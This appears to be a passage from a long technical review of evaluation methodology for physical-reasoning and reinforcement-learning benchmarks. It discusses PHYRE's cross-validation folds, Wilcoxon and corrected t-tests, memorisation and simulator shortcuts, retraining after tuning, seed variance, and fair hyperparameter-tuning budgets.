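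| 8 | 8.94 | 18.98 | 37.33 | 18.35 | 5 |
| 9 | 14.60 | 46.46 | 48.84 | 2.38 | 1 |

DQN-O won every fold. But if one team had tested DQN on fold 9 and another had tested DQN-O on fold 8, the published scores would have been 46 and 37, and the weaker agent would have appeared to lead by 9 points, even if both teams had followed every other rule. This is the strongest argument in PHYRE's data for giving everyone the same splits.

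### Comparing two agents with the Wilcoxon test

When scores vary so much between folds, comparing only the two agents' averages can be misleading. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the difference between the agents within each fold, so a fold that is hard for both does not distort the comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues used the one-sided version, which tests whether a particular agent is better, with a threshold of p = 0.01. They chose the test because it works with few data points and does not assume that the differences follow a normal distribution.

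The test takes the difference between the two agents' scores in each fold, ranks the ten differences by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the folds that the claimed winner lost. The ten ranks total 55, so this sum would average 27.5 if the agents were equally good. A sum close to 0 means that the claimed winner lost few folds, or lost them only narrowly.

The p-value comes from counting. If neither agent were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and the ten folds would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs. Only ten of these give a rank sum of 5 or less:

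- one pattern with no losses
- five patterns with a single loss, at rank 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5
- four patterns with two losses, at ranks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3

The probability of a sum of 5 or less is therefore 10/1,024, or 0.0098, just below the threshold. A sum of 6 brings in four more patterns and raises the probability to 0.0137. So the rank sum against the claimed winner must be at most 5. (Some software uses a normal approximation instead of counting. It gives 0.011 for a sum of 5, so a borderline result can depend on the program.)

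DQN-O lost no folds to DQN, so its rank sum is 0 and p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

Across templates on PHYRE-2B, MEM averages 3.7 and RAND 2.6, with standard deviations larger than the gap, so the summary table gives little reason to prefer either. Pairing the scores by fold shows that MEM scored higher in nine of the ten. RAND won only fold 9, by 0.01 points, the smallest of the ten differences, so the rank sum against MEM is 1 and p = 2/1,024. The advantage is real by this test, but it is only about one point, which hardly matters for solving puzzles.

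Within templates on the same tier, RAND has the higher average, 3.6 against 3.2. But it lost four folds, and the rank sum against it is 16.5, far above 5, so these folds do not show that RAND is better.

The number of folds limits what the test can detect. With six folds, an agent that won all of them would get p = 1/64, or 0.016, which misses the 0.01 threshold. Passing requires at least seven folds, and with ten an agent can narrowly lose one or two and still pass. These calculations treat the folds as independent, but the folds share tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

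### Why memorised actions help less on unseen tasks

PHYRE is deterministic, like the Atari games that the Brute memorised. Its designers relied on unseen test tasks rather than sticky actions or other randomness. A stored solution is certain to work only in the scene where the agent found it, and the test scenes are different.

Small differences can break a stored solution. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) describes a puzzle in which a ball of the right size knocks the green ball off a platform. A smaller ball fails, and so does a ball of the right size placed slightly farther to the left. Moving the bodies in the scene can have as large an effect as moving the added ball.

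MEM replays a fixed list of actions and ignores the scene, so it measures how well an agent can do from memory alone. Across templates on PHYRE-B, it scored 18.5, compared with 13.0 for random guessing and 36.8 for DQN. Memorised actions therefore helped, perhaps because some placements work in many kinds of puzzle, but MEM's advantage over random guessing was less than a quarter of DQN's.

Memorization is a greater risk within templates, because tasks with the same design can share solutions. The designers tried to avoid templates with a "master solution" that works for nearly every task. They checked for these by sampling a million random actions and counting how many tasks each action solved in each template. They acknowledged that some sharing is almost impossible to prevent. PHYRE-2B generally required more varied solutions than PHYRE-B.

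Once memorisation is controlled, determinism is an advantage. A single simulation shows whether an action solves a task, so each of DQN's 100,000 training examples per task has a noise-free label. Researchers can also store and reuse these results, and the package includes a guide to using cached results to train agents faster.

This protection is lost if an agent has encountered the test tasks before. Suppose a team runs DQN-O on the test set, keeps the updated network, and runs it on the same test set again. The network starts the second run already trained on working actions for many of the tasks. An agent that had stored those actions would solve all of those tasks on the first attempt, because the simulator is deterministic. Every evaluation therefore has to start with an agent that retains nothing from earlier evaluations.

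### Running the simulator inside the agent

Even on unseen tasks, an agent could take another shortcut by running its own copy of PHYRE's simulator, trying thousands of balls privately, and submitting one that worked. Because the simulator is deterministic, the official run would give the same result, and the agent would solve the task on its first counted attempt without having learned any physics.

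Bakhtin and colleagues measured how well this could work while testing whether ranking a list of random actions was a reasonable strategy. Their agent OPTIMAL ranks the candidate actions by their true outcomes. With fewer than 100,000 candidates, it solved every task in PHYRE-B and 95 percent of those in PHYRE-2B. Because it tries a working action first whenever the list contains one, its AUCCESS would be about 100 and 95. DQN-O, the best learning agent, scored 56.2 and 39.6 across templates.

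They wrote that such methods violate the spirit of the benchmark, and they discouraged both direct use of the simulator and agents built largely from hand-coded rules specific to PHYRE. They encouraged agents to learn their own approximate model of the physics from training tasks. A network that learns to predict motion is therefore acceptable, but it is less clear how much knowledge of balls, bars and gravity a developer may build into it.

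Researchers can still use the simulator as a diagnostic tool. Girdhar and colleagues showed some agents what would actually happen after an action, to test how well they could recognise a solution when the prediction was perfect. They reported these results separately from those of agents with learned predictions, so readers can tell which scores rely on the simulator.

### Rules without enforcement

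Nothing enforces the rules against using the simulator or tuning with test tasks. Teams install the package, train and score their agents on their own computers, and publish the results themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues also only "discourage" developers from choosing hyperparameters by test performance.

The test tasks are public too, and Bakhtin and colleagues invite developers to explore the tasks in a web player. In the cross-template setting, five templates are held out from the agent's training, but its developer can study all 25 and design a network with them in mind. Whiteson and colleagues would have called this a risk of environment overfitting. Reusing the same tasks in ten folds makes the test tasks more exposed, because almost every test task in one fold is a training task in another. A cache that covers the training tasks of all ten folds therefore also contains actions that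 solve nearly all the test tasks.

A hidden simulator would be easier to detect than tuning on the test tasks. An agent with one would probably score close to 100 and attract attention, and anyone who read its code could find the simulator calls. A team that tried thirty learning rates and kept the one with the best test score might gain only a point or two, and its code would look the same as if it had tuned on the validation tasks.

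## How to divide tasks into folds and whether to retrain after tuning (2019–2026)

Every benchmark designer must decide what to hold out, how large to make each set, how many splits to publish, and what developers should do with the validation tasks after tuning. PHYRE settled these questions with its ten folds and its rule about retraining. These choices determine what a score measures and how confident readers can be in a lead of a few points.

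### Holding out tasks, templates or environments

A designer can hold out single tasks or whole templates, as PHYRE's two settings do, or whole environments, as the 2020 Procgen competition did with its four unreleased games.

The choice matters most when tasks resemble one another. Suppose a designer has 100 puzzles, made up of 50 pairs of near-duplicates, and randomly puts 80 in the training set and 20 in the test set. For any test puzzle, 80 of the other 99 puzzles are in the training set, so its twin has an 80/99, or about 81 percent, chance of being there. Agent A, which mostly remembers solutions, solves every puzzle whose twin it has trained on but only 30 percent of the others. Its expected test score is therefore 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 30, or about 87 percent. Agent B solves 60 percent of puzzles whether or not it has seen the twin.

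On this random split, A leads B by 27 points. If the designer keeps each pair on the same side of the split, A scores 30 percent and B still scores 60. The near-duplicates inflated A's score by 57 points and reversed the ranking, even though both agents faced the same tasks. Publishing the random split would have let others reproduce the error without correcting it.

In PHYRE, the measured benefit of predicting motion depended on whether tasks were split within or across templates. Girdhar and colleagues tested whether an agent chooses better actions if it first predicts how the scene will move. Ten seconds of predicted motion raised the agent's AUCCESS from 76.7 to 80.0 within templates, but across templates the score went from 40.7 to 40.3. A team using only the within-template split would have concluded that prediction helps and missed that the benefit disappears on new templates.

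A larger unit is not always better. If a robot will only face variations of known jobs, a within-template test is closer to its real use. Larger units also leave the designer with fewer to divide into folds.

### Set sizes and the balance of difficulty

A cross-template test set in PHYRE has 500 tasks but only five templates, so an agent's score can depend heavily on which templates are included. Harter, Melnik and colleagues (2020) reported scores for each template in *Solving Physics Puzzles by Reasoning about Paths*. Their agent predicts the path that the green ball should follow, then places a ball to produce it. It averaged 31 across templates, but its scores on individual templates ranged from 3 to 67.

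The standard deviation among those template scores is about 21 points, so the average over five randomly chosen templates would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even if nothing else changed. The cross-template scores of most trained PHYRE agents vary between folds by a similar amount, 7 to 10 points.

The validation set poses a similar problem. Its 400 tasks amount to only four complete templates, so a developer who holds out whole templates chooses a learning rate using just those four. All candidate settings are tested on the same four, which removes some of the noise, but the winning setting may still suit those templates better than others. Enlarging the validation set would help but would leave fewer than the current 16 templates for training.

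Designers can also balance the difficulty of the folds. The agent of Harter and colleagues averaged 59 on the first five templates and 10 on the last five. Stratification, which here means sorting the templates into five bands of difficulty and drawing one from each band for every test set, would prevent such extreme combinations. But the designer needs some agent's scores to define the bands, and another agent may struggle with different templates.

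More folds reduce the effect of luck on the average score, but each one requires at least one more training run. Drawing folds at random can also leave some templates untested. Harter and colleagues give no cross-template score for one of the 25 templates, probably because it never appeared in a test set. If each of ten folds draws five test templates at random, any given template has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being tested, so two or three untested templates would be normal. Dividing the templates into five groups and testing on each group once would cover all of them with half as many folds. Five folds are too few to reach p = 0.01 in PHYRE's Wilcoxon test, but shuffling the templates and dividing them a second time would give ten folds and test each template exactly twice.

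### Why overlapping folds make p-values too small

PHYRE's ten folds reuse the same 2,500 tasks, so their ten scores contain less information than scores from ten separate collections of tasks. When within-template folds are drawn independently, any two share about 100 of their 500 test tasks and about 80 percent of their final training tasks. A few unusual tasks that favour agent A can therefore give it an advantage in several folds.

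Let σ² be the variance of the difference between two agents' scores in one fold, and ρ the correlation between the differences in any two folds. The average difference over J folds then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

Ordinary tests assume that ρ is zero, so the variance is σ²/J and shrinks toward zero as folds are added. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many folds the designer publishes.

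Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, measured how often common tests report a difference between two equally good algorithms. The t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, reported one far too often with repeated random splits and somewhat too often with ten-fold cross-validation. His alternative, 5×2 cross-validation, divides the data in half, trains on each half while testing on the other, and repeats this with five different shuffles. Within each shuffle, neither the two training sets nor the two test sets overlap. The false positive rate was acceptable, but each algorithm learns from only half of the data.

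Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the larger training sets and corrected the standard error instead. They approximated ρ by the test set's share of the data, n_test/(n_train + n_test). The variance S² that a researcher measures between folds estimates only (1 − ρ)σ², because luck common to all the folds does not make them differ. Substituting both into the formula above gives the corrected variance of the average:

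S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train).

PHYRE has ten folds, each with 500 test tasks and 2,000 tasks for final training, so the bracket is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, compared with 0.1 in an ordinary t-test. The standard error is therefore 1.87 times as large. If the approximation of ρ is right, an ordinary one-sided t-test with a threshold of 1 percent would give a false positive about 8 percent of the time. The correction reduces a t-statistic of 3.0 to 1.6, which raises p from 0.0075 to 0.07.

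Large differences remain significant after the correction. DQN-O beat DQN by an average of 19.4 points on PHYRE-B's cross-template folds. The correction lowers the t-statistic from 8.5 to 4.6, which still gives a p-value of about 0.0007. PHYRE's Wilcoxon test does not include a comparable correction.

No correction is exact. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no formula based on a single run of k-fold cross-validation estimates its variance correctly on average for every kind of data. The variance depends partly on how errors in different folds vary together, and one run is not enough to isolate that part. Researchers have to assume something about it, as Nadeau and Bengio did when they assumed that ρ depends only on the sizes of the sets.

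### Retraining or keeping the validated agent

After tuning, a developer can keep the agent that did best on the validation tasks or, as PHYRE requires, train a new one on the training and validation tasks together.

The main argument for retraining is that the agent can also learn from the validation tasks, which have no other use once the developer has chosen the settings. In PHYRE's cross-template setting, this gives the agent 20 training templates instead of 16. In CoinRun, the larger network did much better on new levels after training on eight times as many levels, but PHYRE's increase of a quarter is likely to help much less.

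One argument against retraining is that the developer chose the settings for a smaller training set. Ahmed, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Reasoning Using Dynamics-Aware Models*, trained a version of DQN that also learns which actions lead to similar motion, using 100,000 batches of examples that each covered 64 different tasks. With 1,600 training tasks, each task would appear in about 4,000 batches. With 2,000 tasks, it would appear in 3,200 unless the developer extended training to 125,000 batches. Either way, the new run differs from the one the developer validated.

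Retraining also removes the usual check on when to stop training. Developers often save an agent at intervals during training and keep the version with the best validation score. Once the validation tasks are part of the training set, a high score on them may reflect memorisation. Developers can reuse the best stopping point from tuning, but they have to guess how the extra data changes it.

Finally, nobody has scored the retrained agent on unseen tasks before the test. If the run goes badly because of an unlucky seed, the developer finds out from the test score, and repeating the run for that reason would mean using the test tasks to choose between agents. Keeping the validated agent avoids all three problems but gives up the extra training data. Either policy can be fair if every team follows it, but a team that retrains has the advantage of more training data over one that doesn't.

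The published PHYRE results only hint at how large that advantage is. Ahmed and colleagues report within-template validation scores of 84.7 to 85.1 for versions of their best agent that differ in one setting, and a test score of 86.2. Choosing settings on validation tasks normally raises validation scores above test scores. Retraining on more tasks could explain why the test score is higher here, but the paper doesn't mention retraining, and the validation scores come from four folds while the test score comes from ten.

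### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation puts the tuning process inside a second loop. The developer divides the tasks into, for example, five outer parts and sets one aside as the test set. The developer then selects the settings by k-fold cross-validation on the other four parts, retrains on all four, and scores the agent once on the test set. The developer repeats this process with each of the other outer parts as the test set.

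With ten candidate settings, five outer parts and five inner parts, nested cross-validation takes fifty tuning runs and one final run per outer part, or 255 runs in total. PHYRE's protocol with separate tuning in each of its ten folds would take 110, because each setting needs only one validation run per fold. This is close to nested cross-validation with a single inner split. Using several inner splits makes the choice of settings depend less on one small validation set.

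Nested cross-validation may select a different learning rate in each pass of the outer loop, so the average score does not belong to any single agent. The average estimates how well the algorithm does when a developer tunes it this way, which is usually what a published comparison is about. Nested cross-validation still includes the retraining step and its problems.

### Selecting tasks inside the loop

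The same logic applies to every decision that uses the data, including which tasks a benchmark should contain. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studies whether benchmarks can rank language-model agents correctly with fewer tasks, since a single run can cost hundreds of dollars. It proposes keeping only tasks with a past success rate between 30 and 70 percent, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail provide little information about which agent is better.

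In this study the held-out unit is an agent. If the success rates included the agent whose rank the researcher wants to predict, that agent's own results would influence which tasks remained, and the prediction would look better than it is. Ndzomga therefore selected the tasks inside the cross-validation loop:

1. Set one agent aside.
2. Calculate each task's success rate from the other agents and select the tasks.
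3. Use the other agents to learn how results on the selected tasks relate to the full score.
4. Predict the held-out agent's full score and compare it with the real one.
5. Repeat with each agent in turn.

A stricter version used a group-wise split, like holding out a template. It held out all agents that shared a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. Averaged over all the selection methods, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.91 to 0.87, but the share of variation in the scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Unfamiliar harnesses may not be the whole reason, because holding out a random fifth of the agents reduced that share to 0.46. The paper's headline figures are higher than these averages, but they use the selection method that did best on each benchmark, which is a choice based on test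 results.

The loop also showed that greedy selection overfits. This method adds one task at a time, always the one that most improves predictions for the training agents. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark with 300 tasks and 22 agents, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.61 with the true ones, compared with 0.92 for the fixed difficulty rule. With so many tasks and so few agents, some combinations of tasks match the training agents' scores by luck.

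### Validation when test tasks differ in kind

Validation tasks are useful only if they differ from the training tasks in roughly the way the test tasks do. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for which such validation tasks are hard to obtain. A novice agent has mastered its training tasks but faces unfamiliar ones in the test. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts, with a penalty for using the expert. Developers must choose this policy without access to the expert or the test tasks.

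Ordinary validation would mislead them. On held-out training tasks the novice succeeds alone, so the best policy would be never to ask for help. Danesh and colleagues instead imitated the test with what they had:

- The training tasks stand in for the test tasks.
- The novice stands in for the expert, because it is skilled at the training tasks.
- A weakened novice, trained with the same algorithm on only a few tasks, stands in for the novice.

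They scored every candidate policy in this simulation and selected the best one for the real test.

The simulation works only if the weakened novice is about as bad at the training tasks as the real novice is at the test tasks. Checking this requires the real novice's average test score, so the tuning uses some information from the test. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict test performance without knowing something about how the conditions differ. To save computation, they accepted a weakened novice that scored up to five times the target, as long as it scored no more than half of what the real novice did on the training tasks.

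Danesh and colleagues evaluated more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments from three collections, including Procgen. In most environments, selecting policies under the real test conditions brought little improvement over selecting them in the simulation, with Bossfight and CoinRun as the main exceptions. Better candidate policies would have helped substantially in ten environments. But the researchers had excluded environments in which they could not build a suitable weakened novice, and they observed that their validation method performed poorly in many of those. The good results therefore apply to cases where the developer can imitate the gap between training and test, and a developer who knows nothing about the test cannot tell whether they have imitated it.

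### How later papers used PHYRE's folds

PHYRE's cross-template setting allows a more direct solution, which is to validate on templates that the agent has not trained on. Developers varied in whether they did this and whether they followed the rest of the protocol.

Two more agents complete the comparison. In *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict each object's path. *SlotFormer* (2022) introduced a similar approach that finds the objects in raw images without labels. The table gives AUCCESS on PHYRE-B, with the standard deviation over folds where the paper reports it.

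| Source | Within templates | Across templates | Protocol described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhtin and colleagues, DQN | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 36.8 ± 9.7 | Ten folds, tuning on validation tasks, retraining |
| Harter and colleagues | 62 | 31 | Ten folds, 80 training tasks per template |
| Girdhar and colleagues | 80.0 ± 1.2 | 40.3 ± 8.0 | Ten folds, settings chosen on the first within-template fold |
| Qi and colleagues | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 42.2 ± 7.1 | Ten folds, described as training and test splits |
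| Ahmed and colleagues | 86.2 ± 0.9 | 41.9 ± 8.8 | Ten test folds, variants compared on four validation folds |
| *SlotFormer* | 82.0 ± 1.1 | not tested | Ten folds |

All five later papers kept the ten folds for their main scores, so researchers could copy earlier results into their own tables knowing that every agent had faced the same test tasks. Qi and colleagues used only the first fold to measure how accurately their network predicted motion, but they averaged the puzzle scores over all ten.

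Tuning was less uniform. Ahmed and colleagues compared variants on validation tasks, as the rules require. Girdhar and colleagues chose hyperparameters by AUCCESS on the first within-template fold and used them for the cross-template agents too. They didn't specify whether they measured AUCCESS on that fold's validation or test tasks. Even if they used only validation tasks, many of these were probably test tasks in the other nine folds.

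Retraining is the hardest step to verify. Harter and colleagues used 80 tasks per template, which matches the combined size of PHYRE's within-template training and validation sets and suggests that they trained on both. Neither Girdhar and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues mention retraining, so readers cannot tell whether all the agents in the table learned from the same number of tasks.

The agents also received different information. *SlotFormer* worked from raw images, while the other learning agents in its comparison used the simulator's exact object outlines or positions. The number of candidate actions also varied. Girdhar and colleagues ranked 1,000 actions unless they stated otherwise, while Qi and colleagues and *SlotFormer* ranked 10,000. Girdhar and colleagues found that their agent's score rose almost linearly as the number increased from 1,000 to 10,000.

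A baseline score copied from an earlier paper can be misleading even when the folds are identical. Ahmed and colleagues trained their own DQN without the additional learning signal, and it scored 81.7 on within-template validation tasks, about four points above the 2019 DQN's published test score. Variants with the signal based on object positions scored around 83. Much of their agent's seven-point lead over the published DQN on the test tasks may therefore come from other changes to training.

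Small leads are also hard to judge because the later papers' results tables give averages and standard deviations instead of a score for each of the ten folds. Within templates, Ahmed and colleagues lead Qi and colleagues by 1.0 point. If the two agents' scores vary independently between folds, an ordinary one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, and Nadeau and Bengio's correction raises it to about 0.09. Pairing the scores by fold could resolve this uncertainty, but requires the individual fold scores.

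The choice of baseline affects the cross-template results most. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* reports that most later papers compared their agents with DQN, which it calls slightly worse than DQN-O. Across templates, however, DQN scored 36.8, about 19 points below the 56.2 that DQN-O reached in 2019. The best later cross-template score in the survey is 56, from a 2022 agent. DQN-O continues to learn during the test, so it should not be ranked with agents that don't. But a reader who sees only DQN's score could mistake a 42 for the best result achieved under PHYRE's rules.

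## Tuning budgets and random seeds (2018–2026)

PHYRE's fixed folds give every team the same tasks, but one team can still tune its agent more than another or train it with luckier seeds. Since about 2018, reinforcement learning researchers have measured both effects and found that either can change which algorithm appears better.

### How much scores vary between seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to learn to run, changing only the random seed. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a few will produce very different averages by chance, so the experiment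 shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do.

The same paper shows that the choice of network size can make a baseline look weak. PPO, another standard algorithm, averaged 2,790 on a simulated hopping robot when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. A team that chose the larger network for its own method and reused it for PPO might conclude that PPO cannot learn the task.

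A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect an improvement. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between runs and Δ the true difference between two methods. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning experiments, gives 16 runs per method for a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures correspond to a σ of about 5 points. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small in four maze and robot environments, where the standard deviation averaged 5 to 7 points. By the formula, confirming a 2-point gain there would still take roughly 100 to 170 runs per method.

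Noise is hard to measure with very few runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. In two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the three runs had happened to give similar results.

Pairing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. A team runs both algorithms with each seed and analyses the differences, much as PHYRE pairs scores by fold. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps only if a seed that is good for one algorithm tends to be good for the other. Careless programming can break that link. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with networks of different sizes and one seed for the whole program. The larger network uses more random numbers when it is created, so the environment starts in a different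 state for each agent. Separate seeds for the agent and the environment prevent this.

### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how the number of training runs affects results on Atari 100k, which allows agents only two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score over the games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each and found that estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of the algorithm's average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

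"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended the interquartile mean. With ten runs on each of 26 games, a team has 260 scores. It puts them on a common scale, discards the lowest 65 and highest 65, and averages the remaining 130. A few extreme scores can't dominate this average the way they can dominate an ordinary mean, and it uses far more of the data than a median.

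To show the uncertainty, they added a stratified bootstrap interval:

1. For each game, draw ten runs at random from the ten available, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the 260 drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The confidence intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published Procgen results and found that several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of holding on a randomly chosen game.

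Agarwal and colleagues reject the idea of publishing a fixed list of seeds, similar to PHYRE's published folds, because the list may favour some algorithms and does not show how they perform with other seeds. Using more seeds also reduces only one kind of noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three kinds in an environment with generated maps: luck in training, which more seeds reduce; luck in the choice of maps, which more maps reduce; and luck during scoring, which more test episodes reduce.

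### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Bootstrap intervals describe an agent whose hyperparameters are already fixed, so they do not correct for the bias introduced when a team chooses hyperparameters because they did well on the same seeds.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured this effect in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, the two-jointed arm, and another algorithm, SAC, on Pendulum, a similar balancing task. Their automatic tuning methods included random search and DEHB, which tries many settings in short training runs and continues only with the best. They varied the number of tuning seeds, then ran the chosen settings on ten new test seeds. Each cell below gives the average score on the tuning seeds, then on the test seeds. Lower is better.

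| Tuning seeds | Acrobot, DEHB | Acrobot, random search | Pendulum, DEHB | Pendulum, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 → 341 | 78 → 137 | 112 → 151 | 89 → 168 |
| 3 | 76 → 381 | 88 → 99 | 125 → 145 | 151 → 159 |
| 5 | 79 → 465 | 89 → 117 | 127 → 350 | 135 → 398 |
| 10 | 156 → 465 | 108 → 100 | 742 → 319 | 145 → 150 |

PPO tuned with DEHB on one seed did almost five times worse on new seeds. With PB2, a third tuning method, the result on Pendulum worsened from 78 in tuning to 841 in testing. A team that published the tuning score for its own method and the test score for a baseline could report a large advantage even if the two algorithms were identical.

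Using three tuning seeds instead of one often helped, but using five or ten sometimes made the test score worse. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. Scores also varied widely when tuning was repeated, with a standard deviation of 183 for the first Acrobot result. The experiment is good evidence for separating tuning seeds from test seeds, but weak evidence about how many tuning seeds to use.

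The remedy is to choose hyperparameters on one group of seeds and report scores only from another, as with validation and test sets. Eimer and colleagues extend this separation to everything that can vary, including levels, starting states and the agent's own random choices. They also ask researchers to give every method, including baselines, the same tuning budget, and to publish the seeds, the range of settings and the search method.

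A fair tuning budget can be small. IDAAC, a well-known Procgen algorithm, was published with settings that its developers found in 810 training runs. Eimer and colleagues tuned it on three Procgen games using the tuning method DEHB, with budgets of 16 and 64 runs. Both budgets achieved a better average rank than the published settings.

### Two-stage tuning step by step

Patterson and colleagues describe a common procedure that puts this separation into practice. Suppose a team wants to compare two algorithms in one environment.

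1. The team lists the settings it will try for each algorithm, with the same number for both. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and the other has two, it might try six values of the first and a grid of 3 × 2 values for the second.
2. It runs every setting with several seeds, for example ten, and averages the scores.
3. It checks whether the best value lies at the edge of the range. If so, the best choice may lie outside, and the team widens the range and returns to step 2.
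4. It runs the best setting of each algorithm with new seeds, for example 100.
5. It reports only the scores from step 4.

The new seeds remove the upward bias that comes from picking the setting with the highest score. The final score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but that may not be the best setting, because the candidates can easily be ranked wrongly from ten runs. Two-stage tuning therefore tends to underestimate what an algorithm could achieve. The 100 final runs also give a narrow confidence interval that doesn't include the uncertainty in choosing the setting.

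Repeating both stages with fresh seeds would show this uncertainty, but 100 repeats of a search over 20 settings with ten runs each would take 20,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a bootstrap version that needs only the original 200 runs. It redraws ten runs with replacement for each setting, records the highest average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results includes the uncertainty about which setting is best. But each repeat records the highest of several noisy averages, so the upward bias that the second stage was meant to remove can return.

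Some recent work follows the two-stage method only in part. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tunes with four seeds and reports its main results with ten new ones. For one collection of robot tasks, however, it tunes on two of the five tasks in each group and reports scores on all five, including the two used for tuning.

### One setting for every environment

Researchers usually apply two-stage tuning separately in each environment. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, require a single setting for all environments:

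1. Run every setting in every environment with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale. A score becomes the fraction of all recorded scores in that environment, from every algorithm and setting, that are lower.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average over all environments.
4. Run that setting many more times in each environment and report the results.

To test the method, they ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting in six small environments and treated the resulting rankings as correct. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. The table shows how often a paper that tuned separately in each environment would have ranked the algorithms wrongly.

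| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With one setting for all six environments, three tuning seeds were enough to find the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated papers. Three seeds in six environments give 18 scores for each setting, so luck in any one run matters less. The procedure took about 1,760 hours of processor time, compared with 2,210 for separate tuning with ten runs.

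The contrast is smaller than it looks, because one overall ranking is easier to get right than six separate ones. The simulated papers also used 250 runs for the final scores, which is feasible because the method evaluates only one setting per algorithm. Rankings within individual environments remained unreliable.

The requirement to use one setting for all environments also exposed a weakness in DeepQ, a neural-network agent. DeepQ looked dependable when tuned separately for each environment, but with a single setting it did worse than random play in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

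Patterson and colleagues also tried tuning on only some of the environments, as the 2013 Atari split does. They chose two of the six at random, tuned with 100 runs per setting, and scored the algorithms on all six. The ranking now varied greatly depending on which two they chose, even though each setting had far more runs than before. In Lunar Lander, settings tuned on other environments often did worse than random play.

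This complicates Castro's advice to keep tuning and evaluation environments disjoint where possible. The 2024 benchmark tunes on the same environments it uses for final scores, which risks environment overfitting. Holding out environments tests for this, but two tuning environments were too few to produce stable rankings. The rankings were unstable partly because these algorithms' best settings do not transfer well between environments. A larger group of tuning environments might work better, though according to the 2023 guide, researchers know little about how to choose one.

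### Rankings and tuning in 160,000 training runs

Castro gives an example of a ranking that depended on tuning. SimPLe's developers reported that it beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but later researchers found that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. Such cases show that weak baselines exist, but not how common they are.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It covers algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. The researchers trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset.

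One study compared its tuned agents with versions that used the original developers' code and recommended settings, or the closest available ones. On 49 shared datasets, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL with the recommended settings but below it after tuning. Both rankings were the same under the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a target score.

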